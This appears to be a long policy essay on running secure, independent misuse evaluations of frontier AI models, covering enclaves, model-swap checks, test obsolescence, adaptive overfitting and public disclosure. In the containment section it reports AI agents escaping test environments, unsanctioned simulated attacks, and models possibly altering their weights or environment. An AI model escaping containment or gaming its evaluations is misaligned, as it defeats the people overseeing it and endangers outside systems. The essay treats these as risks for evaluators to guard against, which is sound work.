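The 2026 trial was an advance, but it protected the evaluators less than the term "double-blind" implies. The software that ran the model still contained some of Google's proprietary code, because removing it all would have taken too much engineering. As a result, the evaluators could not have all of the software inspected or checked against an approved list, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild an exact copy of the operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and the trial relied on Google's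 own services to sign and verify the attestation.

An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer don't conspire against them. In this trial the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model. There is no sign that Google abused its position, but an evaluator with weapons-related questions should want another company to host the machine and someone else to verify the attestation. The 2024 rehearsal was better in this respect, because it ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation.

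The model was also easier to test secretly than many frontier models would be. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was already on sale, so the trial kept its weights secret but not its existence, and it fitted on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its parameters. Spreading a model over many chips also creates new ways for information to leak, for instance through the timing of messages between them.

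Enclaves can also have ordinary bugs. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's audit of an AI service that processes users' messages in enclaves so that Meta can't read them. The auditors found 28 problems before launch, eight of them severe, and Meta patched the vulnerabilities that compromised users' privacy. An enclave for testing models would need the same kind of audit before anyone trusted it with a dangerous test.

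### Is the tested model the one people get?

A signed score identifies the file the enclave ran, but the developer might later sell a different one. Bucknall and colleagues think developers would clearly be tempted to swap, because the model that does best in a safety test may not be the one customers like best. Beers and Toner list protection against swapping among the features OpenMined could add.

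As a first step, Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the version works. This would be easy to introduce and would help people compare results, but it relies on developers to label versions honestly. A fingerprint is harder to fake because it is computed from the model's weights. However, it can't show how much two versions differ, since a trivial correction changes the fingerprint as completely as a new round of training.

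Honest developers will often need to change a model after handing it over for testing. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the results no longer apply to the version on sale. The developer should therefore tell the evaluator about every such change, and the evaluator should decide which tests to repeat.

The evaluator can also buy an ordinary account after launch and compare the two versions. Suppose the version of Heron submitted for sale answers 82% of 200 harmless mechanical questions correctly, and the Institute then puts 200 similar questions to the public version. Even if the two are identical, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to:

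1.96 × √(2 × 0.82 × 0.18 / 200) ≈ 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points

This check would detect a crude substitute, but not a version that the developer had retrained only on locks. Using the secret lock questions would reveal more, but each use would expose them to the developer and make the test less useful.

The helpful-only version, on which a capability evaluation mainly depends, is harder still to check because it never goes on sale, so the evaluator can't buy an account and compare. Someone has to examine the developer's training records to confirm that the helpful-only Heron and the public Heron came from the same underlying model. Evaluators inside the company are well placed to do this, and so is a regulator that can demand the records.

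In the longer term, the public version could run in enclaves too, and customers' software could check its fingerprint automatically. WhatsApp's service shows that a large company will run AI this way when privacy is a selling point. Developers would need a stronger incentive, or a law, to do it for evaluators.

### A genuine score from a poor test

An enclave works best with a fixed set of questions, but getting a model's best performance requires revising the prompts and tools many times. In the 2024 rehearsal, everything except the file transfers and the computing took almost 27 minutes. At that rate, approving 50 revisions would take more than 22 hours of joint calls. Later approvals would probably be faster, but an evaluator with five days would still be tempted to stop early and report a score that a patient attacker could beat.

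The developer could instead approve a program that lets the evaluator send any prompt and read the answers over an encrypted connection. Red-teamers could then work freely without revealing their methods. But the developer would be approving an open channel rather than a particular test, so it would want to limit the number of queries.

The signature on a score also can't show that the questions were good. If the Institute marked Heron against a wrong answer key, the enclave would still sign the wrong score. Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to catch, because the people who know the model best never see the test. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic on an early audit by METR, then called ARC. After reading the final report, Anthropic realised it could have helped the auditors find worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach.

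Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators can get much of this benefit from deeper access and more information, and that independence may be worth having to rediscover some things the developer already knows. As a compromise, Heron's developer could show the Institute how to get the best results from the model on harmless repair tasks, and the Institute could apply those techniques to its secret questions. Another expert, who didn't help write the test and doesn't work for the developer, could check the answer key.

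### Keeping the test site secure

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and acted against real systems. A test site therefore has to contain the model as well as keep intruders out.

Enclaves are designed mainly to keep the model and the test secret. They can also help contain a model that only answers questions, because an enclave set up for a double-blind test allows no remote login and tightly restricts outgoing messages. An agent in a cyber test is harder to contain, since it needs tools and a network to attack, and any outside connection could let it escape. Simulating the outside world is safer. In September the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, where they could not harm outsiders.

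Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could also stop a misbehaving model. If the model altered its weights or its test environment, the fingerprint would no longer match and the enclave would halt. Their method records the software's fingerprint as it loads, so this would work only if the enclave kept checking the fingerprint while the model ran. It also wouldn't stop a model that escaped through an existing security flaw without altering anything.

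Secrecy and containment can conflict. If the evaluator has the developer's logging switched off to protect the questions, the people most likely to recognise strange behaviour can no longer see what the model is doing. The evaluator then has to monitor the model in real time and keep complete records of what it does. Someone also has to be able to stop the test immediately. In the enclave design, only the party that launches the enclave can turn it off, so the evaluator and the developer should agree beforehand when that party must do so and how the other can request it.

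Much of the remaining work is ordinary security. Hurel and colleagues recommend assessing an evaluator's defences before giving it access, and using physical security keys. They also want evaluators to have rules for storing and deleting transcripts, which are especially important in misuse testing. They rate access to the computers that run the model as the hardest kind to detect and revoke, so it needs special care.

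A government facility or a shared secure site could spread the cost of these precautions over many tests, but a single break-in there could expose several developers' models and the most dangerous questions. Such a site should hold each model only while testing it, and keep the question sets on separate systems.

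## When must scenarios and thresholds change?

A well-written, securely run misuse test can still mislead if it is out of date. Tests become outdated for three reasons. Models improve until they pass everything in the test. Questions leak, or developers learn about them indirectly by having their models scored many times. Attackers also change their methods, so a test may accurately measure how much a model helps with a kind of attack that people no longer use.

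### How fast does a test fall behind?

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that AI time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. If an evaluator last revised a test t months ago, the time horizon of the best models has since grown by a factor of:

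2^(t / 3.6)

Over a year, the length of the tasks models can handle would grow by a factor of 2^3.33, or about 10. If a test's hardest tasks matched the best models in January, the best models the next January could handle tasks ten times as long. Over 30 days, the longest review the American order provides for, the factor is only about 1.2. A test therefore becomes only slightly outdated during one review, but much more so if nobody updates it between reviews.

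METR's figure applies only loosely to misuse. Two estimates for hacking, which is close to software engineering, show slower growth. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the UK institute's February 2026 estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time, down from 8 months in November 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, from a Lyptus Research study that involved ten professional security experts. At those rates, a yearly revision would lag by a factor of about 6 or 4. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of the UK institute's trends predicted, so the current pace for hacking may be closer to METR's figure.

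Progress may also be slower where a computer can't check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, and reported that other areas may not show it to the same extent. Someone growing a pathogen has to judge whether a culture looks healthy, and no program scores that judgment. The laboratory trial with 153 beginners can't be used to estimate a doubling time for biology, because it tested only one generation of models.

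Even for software, a tenfold increase in the time a task takes does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that it was much easier for models to move from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

The growth rate is also better established than the time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At METR's rate, that is more than four months of progress. The trend is good enough for deciding how often to review a test, but not for setting a threshold such as "can carry out a 40-hour attack".

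Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks also exaggerate what models can do in practice. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths estimated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's figure for work inside the company and 41 times Google's. Real attacks are messy too, so cyber tests may exaggerate in the same way, but a criminal who attacks a thousand networks doesn't need to succeed 80% of the time.

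### Tests that models outgrew

In 2023, many evaluators still tested models with written questions. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a 2025 talk, describes how the UK institute moved early to automated capture-the-flag exercises, partly because it had so little time with each unreleased model. The institute later added cyber ranges.

By spring 2026, the best models had reached the limit of those exercises. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite on every attempt, although each would take an expert an estimated eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI lifted a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Without the cap, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

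The ranges remained useful only a little longer. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. It also finished the industrial control system, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Improving an existing model can therefore make a test obsolete.

The UK institute is responding with new ranges and active defences. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes one way to build such ranges, with AI defenders that strengthen a network, watch for intruders and respond to them. In experiments, the defenders significantly reduced attackers' success. But upgrading the defender changes the difficulty of the test, so evaluators need to keep one version of the defender fixed to compare models over time.

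Others have added more or longer tasks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes expanding PACEbench, a test of automated hacking, to 32 environments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used 50 challenges from Irregular, of which 40 tested single skills and ten required a sustained attack with several stages. The Beam model solved fewer than half of those ten, so evaluators can still use them to measure improvement in stronger models.

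Evaluators also have to rebuild a range between runs. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model take advantage of progress that another had already made against a target. If nobody resets the range, a model could get credit for work that a stronger model did.

Renewing test tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost over $1 million, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. If the tasks had to double in length every 3.6 months, the same exercise would cost more than $10 million a year later, or two-thirds of CAISI's annual budget.

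Evaluators save money by timing people on only some of the tasks. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. AI can't yet take over writing the tests. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

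### When attackers change their methods

Until 2025, most documented misuse of language models involved people using them for help with tasks such as writing better phishing messages, developing malware faster or translating. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a shift since then towards models that carry out operations themselves. A test written in 2024 to assess a chatbot's advice would miss that danger.

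Scenarios must also account for open models. According to the same paper, China's Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent the attempts. An attacker who can download a model like this has less reason to spend 40 hours getting past a closed model's refusals, so scenario writers need to ask what the closed model would add to what the open one already provides.

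Evaluators should sometimes drop a scenario regardless of the score, for example if the manufacturer of Heron's practice lock replaces every lock of that type. Someone has to keep checking for such changes, because they won't be visible in the test scores.

### How repeated scoring wears out a test

A secret test can wear out even if nobody leaks a question. Each score reveals a little about the answers, and a developer who adjusts a model after every score can gradually fit it to the test. Let n be the number of items and k the number of submissions. If the developer fixes all k submissions before seeing any score, the largest error grows roughly like:

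√(log k / n)

If each submission responds to earlier scores, the error can grow like:

√(k / n)

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives the second formula as the worst case for questions with two possible answers.

Suppose the Lock Institute tests Heron's safety filter on 200 secret requests, half from thieves and half from owners who have lost their keys. The filter has to block the thieves and help the owners. The developer submits 200 useless filters, each of which in effect tosses a coin for every request but always treats the same request the same way. The filters should get about 50% right on average, and the best will get about 60% by luck.

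The developer can do much better by using the scores to reverse the decisions of every filter that scored below 50%, then combining all 200 filters by majority vote. The combined filter would get about 79% right, even though the developer has never seen a request and the filter can't recognise a thief. On 200 new requests, it would get only about 50% right.

This is a worst case that ordinary developers seldom pursue so deliberately. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined more than 100 machine-learning competitions in which people repeatedly submitted models for scoring on the same data. They compared the public rankings with final rankings based on data used only once, and found little evidence of serious distortion. Feldman and colleagues also show that the worst case is milder when each question has many possible answers.

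That is reassuring for large tests, but misuse tests are often small. With 10,000 items and 50 adaptive submissions, √(k / n) is 0.07. With the same number of submissions on the 50 challenges used for Beam, it would be 1, so the formula would set no useful limit on the error. Developers of a model near a threshold also have a strong reason to keep adjusting it until it passes.

### A reusable test and what it costs

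*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a remedy called the reusable holdout. A holdout is a set of items that developers keep out of training and use only for checking. The paper's method, Thresholdout, puts a program between the developer and the holdout.

In the Heron example, the Institute would give the developer 200 practice requests and keep another 200 secret. Whenever the developer submitted a filter, the program would compare the filter's scores on the two sets. If the scores were close, the program would report only that they were close. If they were far apart, the filter would probably have memorized the practice requests, and the program would return a score with random noise added. Either way, the developer would learn very little about the secret requests.

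Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of safe checks can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided the number of times the scores disagree is at most proportional to the square of the holdout's size. Once a developer reaches this limit, the evaluator needs new items.

The protection also reduces precision. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives an error bound for Thresholdout that is never smaller than T / √β, where T is the permitted gap between the two scores and β is the accepted chance of a larger error. With a gap of 4 percentage points and a 5% chance of error, the bound is at least about 18 points. Actual errors will usually be smaller, but the bound alone could not show whether a filter that scored 82% met a standard of 80%.

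The practice set may be an even bigger problem for misuse tests. It has to resemble the secret set, so in biology the evaluator would be handing over realistic dangerous questions. The method is therefore better suited to testing whether a filter recognises suspicious requests than whether a model can help make a weapon.

Revealing less about each result is a cheaper way to keep a test reliable for longer. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a competition leaderboard that updates a team's score only when a submission clearly beats the team's previous best. A misuse evaluator could go further and report only whether the model is above or below the threshold. After k yes-or-no answers, the chance of a badly misleading result is at most 2^k times what it would be for one fresh test. If that chance starts at one in 100,000, ten answers raise it to at most about one in 100. A starting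 chance that low requires a large test or a generous margin of error.

Developers need details about a model's failures to fix them. An evaluator could keep a separate set of test items for this purpose, show the developer how the model failed on them, and then retire them. The items that decide whether the model passes would stay secret.

### NIST's platform with withheld data

In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform for testing models on data that their developers never see (NIST, 2026). Data providers submit a private dataset and a task, model providers submit models, and NIST runs the tests and scores the results as a neutral host. Participation is voluntary.

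AITE, which doesn't test for misuse, started with results from a single model on three image-analysis tasks, involving quantum dots, genomics and events in videos. NIST plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks, datasets or subjects, but has set no firm dates. NIST also warns in its *FAQs* not to expect results on so few tasks to carry over to new ones.

The arrangement would still be useful for misuse evaluation. Several specialist groups could each contribute secret questions without showing them to one another or to developers, and NIST could replace a set that is no longer useful without rebuilding the platform. Tests based on classified knowledge would have to run elsewhere, because NIST protects submissions as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that is not classified. NIST would also have to keep misuse results off its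 public leaderboard, which would otherwise show malicious users which models could help them most.

### A revision procedure

Evaluators need both fixed dates and events that trigger an earlier revision. At METR's rate, a quarterly review of cyber tests would keep the lag below a factor of 1.8. A yearly date makes more sense for biological trials with volunteers, which take months to run. The triggers might look like this:

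| Event | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| The best model passes about 70% of the test | Starts writing a harder version |
| Someone finds test items in public or in training data | Retires them and checks which past scores they affected |
| Investigators confirm an attack by a route the scenarios omit | Writes a new scenario |
| An open model reaches the level of a recent closed one | Updates what the attacker in the scenario already has |
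| A developer improves a tested model or gives it new tools | Reruns the test before relying on the old result |

The first trigger comes well before models pass every task because the evaluator needs time to run the old and new tests on the same models. Suppose three versions of Heron score 40%, 55% and 70% on the old test and 20%, 32% and 44% on the new one. Every 15 points on the old test correspond to 12 on the new one, so an old threshold of 60% becomes 36%. If all three had scored 100% on the old test, the evaluator could not have converted the threshold. A real comparison would need more models and a margin of error.

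METR made this kind of comparison in January 2026, when it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the plausible range fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. METR also found that the trend depended somewhat on the mix of tasks. It could not compare growth rates over the whole period because it had not rerun every earlier model. Evaluators should therefore try to keep access to older models after developers stop selling them.

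Replacing a quarter of the items at each review would cost less than writing a new test every time. The remaining items would let evaluators compare results across versions, though the ones kept longest would stop being useful first. Evaluators can publish harmless items when they retire them, so that outsiders can check their quality, but should keep dangerous ones confidential.

### Moving a threshold quietly

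New evidence can be a good reason to move a threshold. A human trial might show that a test score overstated the danger, or that beginners need less help than experts thought. The risk is that someone moves the threshold because a valuable model has just failed.

Someone could achieve the same result by lowering the cap on tokens instead of changing the threshold. AISI keeps the cap low on its narrow suite so that results stay comparable over time, but it allows up to 100 million tokens on its ranges and expects models would do better with more. Each report should therefore give two results, one from a fixed setup and one from the evaluator's best attempt to bring out what the model can do.

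A threshold can move even when nobody rewrites it. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a model receives the "Critical" rating only if it makes a decisive contribution that a released open model, or a frontier model without robust protections, could not have made. As those comparison models improve, a new model needs more ability to receive the same rating. This is another reason to keep a comparison group without AI.

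Outsiders couldn't detect any such change in the American cyber process. Executive Order 14409 tells agencies to "develop and maintain" the classified benchmark, but sets no dates for revising it and doesn't require agencies to give a reason for changing the threshold. The related framework is also unpublished. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for them.

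Even a secret threshold can have a reliable record of changes. Each entry should give the old and new thresholds, the evidence for the change, the people who approved it and the test results they had already seen. It should also list the earlier models that would have received a different verdict. Evaluators could apply a tighter threshold at once but a looser one only to models they have not yet started testing. This would delay some harmless models, but it would prevent anyone from loosening a threshold to pass a model that is failing.

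### How the Federal Reserve revises its bank tests

For more than a decade, the Federal Reserve has publicly revised its annual test of whether large American banks could keep lending through a severe recession. It writes new hypothetical scenarios each year under a published policy, then uses its own models to calculate each bank's losses. The results help determine how much capital a bank must hold.

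The recent dispute was over those models, which banks could not see in full. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed publishing them for comment. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* quotes Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, as complaining that the board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable". Banks have a reasonable case for seeing the calculation that sets their capital requirements. But a bank that knows the model exactly could rearrange its holdings to get a better result without becoming safer, just as an AI developer could train a model on known questions.

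In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised that year's scenarios but kept the existing capital requirements until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that reflected public comments. AI evaluators could likewise keep an old threshold in force while people debate its replacement. They could also write a review like the Federal Reserve's, which went through the scenarios part by part, summarised the comments and explained the changes.

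Testers could not publish misuse scenarios as freely as the Federal Reserve publishes its stress-test scenarios, because a detailed misuse scenario could help an attacker, while a hypothetical recession doesn't help anyone cause a real one. Public consultation may also attract fewer critics than its supporters hope, since the Fed received only five comments on its 2026 scenarios.

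## What can the public be told?

Most facts about a misuse test are harmless to publish. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing how long a test took or which organisation ran it, while the public needs both facts to judge the result. It is harder to decide what to publish about the result itself and the strength of the safeguards, because the public most wants to know these and attackers can sometimes use them.

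### Ten things an evaluator could disclose

The least an evaluator can disclose is that it tested a particular model. Readers then know that the developer didn't skip the test, and neither an attacker nor a developer trying to game the test learns anything useful. The evaluator should wait until launch day to announce the test, and it has to name the model. No one can tell from CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations whether a given model was among them. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Google said in July it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to the US government before release. This shows that the government had access, but not that anyone tested the model.

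Naming the evaluator lets readers consider its skill, its independence and who paid it. Thieves also learn who holds the questions and transcripts, which is a real risk for a small nonprofit. But developers often name outside evaluators in system cards already, so anonymity would give evaluators very little protection. An evaluator can still withhold its staff's names and where it stores the material.

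The model version shows whether the evaluator tested the product on sale, an earlier model or the helpful-only version. An arbitrary identifier is enough for this and reveals nothing confidential.

How far the public can trust a reassuring result depends on how much access and time the evaluator had. An attacker who learned that a test was short might conclude that weaknesses remain, but most attackers would assume that anyway. If developers and evaluators leave these details out, it is more likely because a short test embarrasses them both than because the details would help an attacker.

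A published list of the subjects tested lets readers see which subjects the testers left out. Broad headings such as "cyber" and "biological" are safe to publish, because attackers already know that evaluators worry about them. Narrow headings are riskier. If the list named one pathogen, attackers would learn that experts take it seriously, and the developer would learn which questions to train the model to refuse.

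Readers also need to know what type of method was used, since question sets, cyber ranges and human trials tend to go wrong in different ways. Knowing the type does not help an attacker. A developer who learned that a test was multiple-choice could prepare its model for that format, but could often have guessed the format from the evaluator's earlier publications.

The most important item is whether the model crossed the threshold. If people can use the model only through the developer's service, an attacker gains little from learning that it did, because the safeguards still apply. But the same result can draw attackers to a model that anyone can download. For example, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, reports that a downloadable Chinese model matched one of Anthropic's strongest on three new cyber ranges and refused none of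 the tasks. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

The institute was probably right to publish. A criminal can download the model and find out cheaply what it can do, but the people who run a hospital network are unlikely to build a cyber range to learn the same thing.

Seeing repeated scores helps a developer game the test, so the evaluator can report only whether a result is above or below the threshold while testing continues. At launch, the public needs one figure with its margin of error, because "below the threshold" could mean a ratio of 1.1 or 2.9.

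The strength of the safeguards is the most sensitive item. Publishing it helps customers and regulators, but it also helps attackers choose between models. If Heron's refusals hold for 40 hours and a rival model's hold for four minutes, an attacker will use the rival model. The evaluator should therefore wait until the developer has repaired the safeguards before publishing a low figure, and could then use rough bands such as "hours", "days" and "weeks". If the developer can't repair them, readers need to know why it is still releasing the model.

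Publishing the decision shows whether the test changed anything. The developer might have delayed the launch, limited which customers got access, strengthened the model's refusals or gone ahead without changes. Attackers learn nothing from this beyond what they will see at launch. Other developers learn what to expect if they get a similar result. That would have been useful in June, when officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 without publishing any criteria.

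Finally, an evaluator can state what it withheld and why, so that readers know how far to trust the rest. The description should name the category of information without hinting at its contents. For example, an evaluator can safely write "We withheld one way past the safeguards", but adding "that uses translation" would give most of the method away. Anthropic and OpenAI did this reasonably well in December, when they announced cryptographic weaknesses without naming any algorithms.

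### STREAM, a reporting standard

Developers' system cards leave many of these facts out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what system cards should contain when they report chemical and biological tests. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". It has 28 criteria in six groups, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

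| Group | What the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The danger the test concerns, the score that would rule it in or out, and one sample question with an answer |
| Construction and marking | The number and type of questions, and how people or programs marked the answers |
| Drawing out performance | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and how testers got the best from the model |
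| Results | Typical or best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and scores under other conditions |
| Comparison | How people did on the same test, or why that comparison would not make sense and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, the evidence that would overturn it, a forecast, the time allowed to study the results before release, and any notable disagreement |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking, so fewer than 28 apply to any one test. A marker rates each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. A partial rating requires certain minimum details, and a full rating requires all or most of a longer list.

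Under STREAM, a developer can leave hazardous detail out of the public document if it shows the detail to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and prints a statement from that party. Suppose Heron's developer can't publish a sample question because it describes a real weakness in a lock. The Lock Institute could read the question and state publicly that it resembles the rest of the test and is relevant to theft. The developer would get credit for that element. McCaslin and colleagues flag the criteria most likely to need this treatment, but let developers use it for others too.

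This is a good compromise because readers get a statement from a named outside organisation where they would otherwise get nothing. It works only if that organisation is competent, independent and free to speak. An American developer might reasonably ask CAISI for such a statement, but it isn't clear that CAISI could sign one while officials restrict what it publishes.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three documents from spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully satisfied by at least one document for at least one test, and another eight were only partially satisfied. No document met the remaining seven. No developer included a sample question, fully described how it had drawn out the model's performance,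 or said what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong.

Individual tests scored below that combined figure. One test of o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part, and another met 8 of 22. The best-reported test of Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the best-reported test of Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19.

Missing details can change what a result means. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model can help with laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. OpenAI gave o3 a version in which it had to choose one correct answer to each question. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later had both models identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but not that this easier format might hide an improvement. The omission was understandable because SecureBio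 hadn't yet published its recommended method.

Google DeepMind's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. The original chart showed readers that the model was better than the last one, but not that it was at about the level of an expert.

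Anthropic's description of a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons was too brief for readers to tell whether the questions tested memory or planning. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question, with dangerous words blacked out if necessary, as OpenAI had done in an earlier document. One question reveals very little of the test to a developer or an attacker but lets outside experts see how hard the test is.

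All three authors had helped write STREAM, so they had an interest in showing that it was needed. They reduced the risk of bias by having two people mark most tests separately and by sending the results to the companies for comment. They also chose companies that already disclosed more than most. The three documents appeared before the standard, so the scores are a starting point and don't show how developers report in late 2026.

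STREAM measures how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could score highly by fully and honestly describing a useless set of questions, although a full description would make it easier to see that the questions were useless. The first version excludes red-teaming and trials with volunteers. McCaslin and colleagues think STREAM would be fairly easy to extend to cyberattacks.

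### Results before and after safeguards

STREAM recommends reporting which safeguards were on during a test. Bowen and colleagues also want developers to test each model with and without safeguards and report both results. They analysed leading companies' disclosures and found that the companies rarely tested both versions, used non-standardised methods, and often reported results too vaguely to guide policy.

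The arithmetic shows why one figure isn't enough. Let s₀ be the success rate of beginners without Heron, s₁ their success rate with the unrestricted version, and b the share of beginners who can get past the refusals. If everyone else gets no help, the uplift ratio for the version on sale is:

U = [b × s₁ + (1 − b) × s₀] / s₀

In the invented trial, s₀ was 10% and s₁ was 50%. If 5% of beginners get past the refusals, overall success is 12% and the ratio is 1.2. If half get past them, success is 30% and the ratio is 3, which is the threshold. The formula assumes that people who get past the refusals are no better with locks than the rest. Persistent people may well be better at both, in which case the true ratio would probably be higher.

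A second model might know hardly anything useful about locks, so that its s₁ is only 12%. Its ratio would also be 1.2, even if it never refused. The public would see the same figure for both models, although a new jailbreak could raise Heron's ratio to 5 overnight and could not do the same to the second model's. If only the result without safeguards were published, Heron would look equally dangerous whether its refusals were weak or excellent.

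Developers may worry that a result from a version nobody can buy will alarm people, but they can address this by publishing the result for the public version beside it. A better objection is that publishing both results could show attackers which models combine strong abilities with weak safeguards. Bowen and colleagues would require companies to disclose both results to approved government bodies but let them disclose less to the public. The government could then learn of a dangerous combination immediately, and the public could learn of it once it was fixed.

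### How the American reports stopped

The US government used to publish much more. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and the UK's AI Security Institute published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The UK institute lists both among its publications. CAISI later published comparisons of Chinese and American models and research on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

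On June 9, 2026, a week after President Trump signed the order on frontier models, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story and names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies.

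The reported background was concern that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. There was also a dispute over responsibilities, because some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort", but that doesn't explain why part of the government had to stop publishing.

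On June 30, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. His office published the full letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd argued that open findings help other researchers and test developers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He supported the NSA's role and asked for CAISI to work alongside it. He wanted publication only "to the extent possible", so officials could have agreed and still withheld anything dangerous.

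### What the Kimi K3 assessment disclosed

CAISI's next public result was the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published jointly with the UK institute on July 23. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had launched Kimi K3 a week earlier and was due to publish the model's weights shortly after the assessment.

The main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far a model gets in turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best downloadable model. The leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any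 code on the target. The leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On The Last Ones, a 32-step range, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the American models to step 28.5.

In some ways this is a good example of disclosure. The two institutes published the number of tasks and the margins of error, and explained that the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run. They also warned that their overall estimate of Kimi K3's ability was less certain because it came from a single benchmark.

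The assessment doesn't name the American models, and readers can't tell how many went into the averages or how much they differed. The anonymity may not have hidden much, though. The assessment mentions models that completed the range in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and the UK institute had already reported that Mythos Preview completed it in 6.

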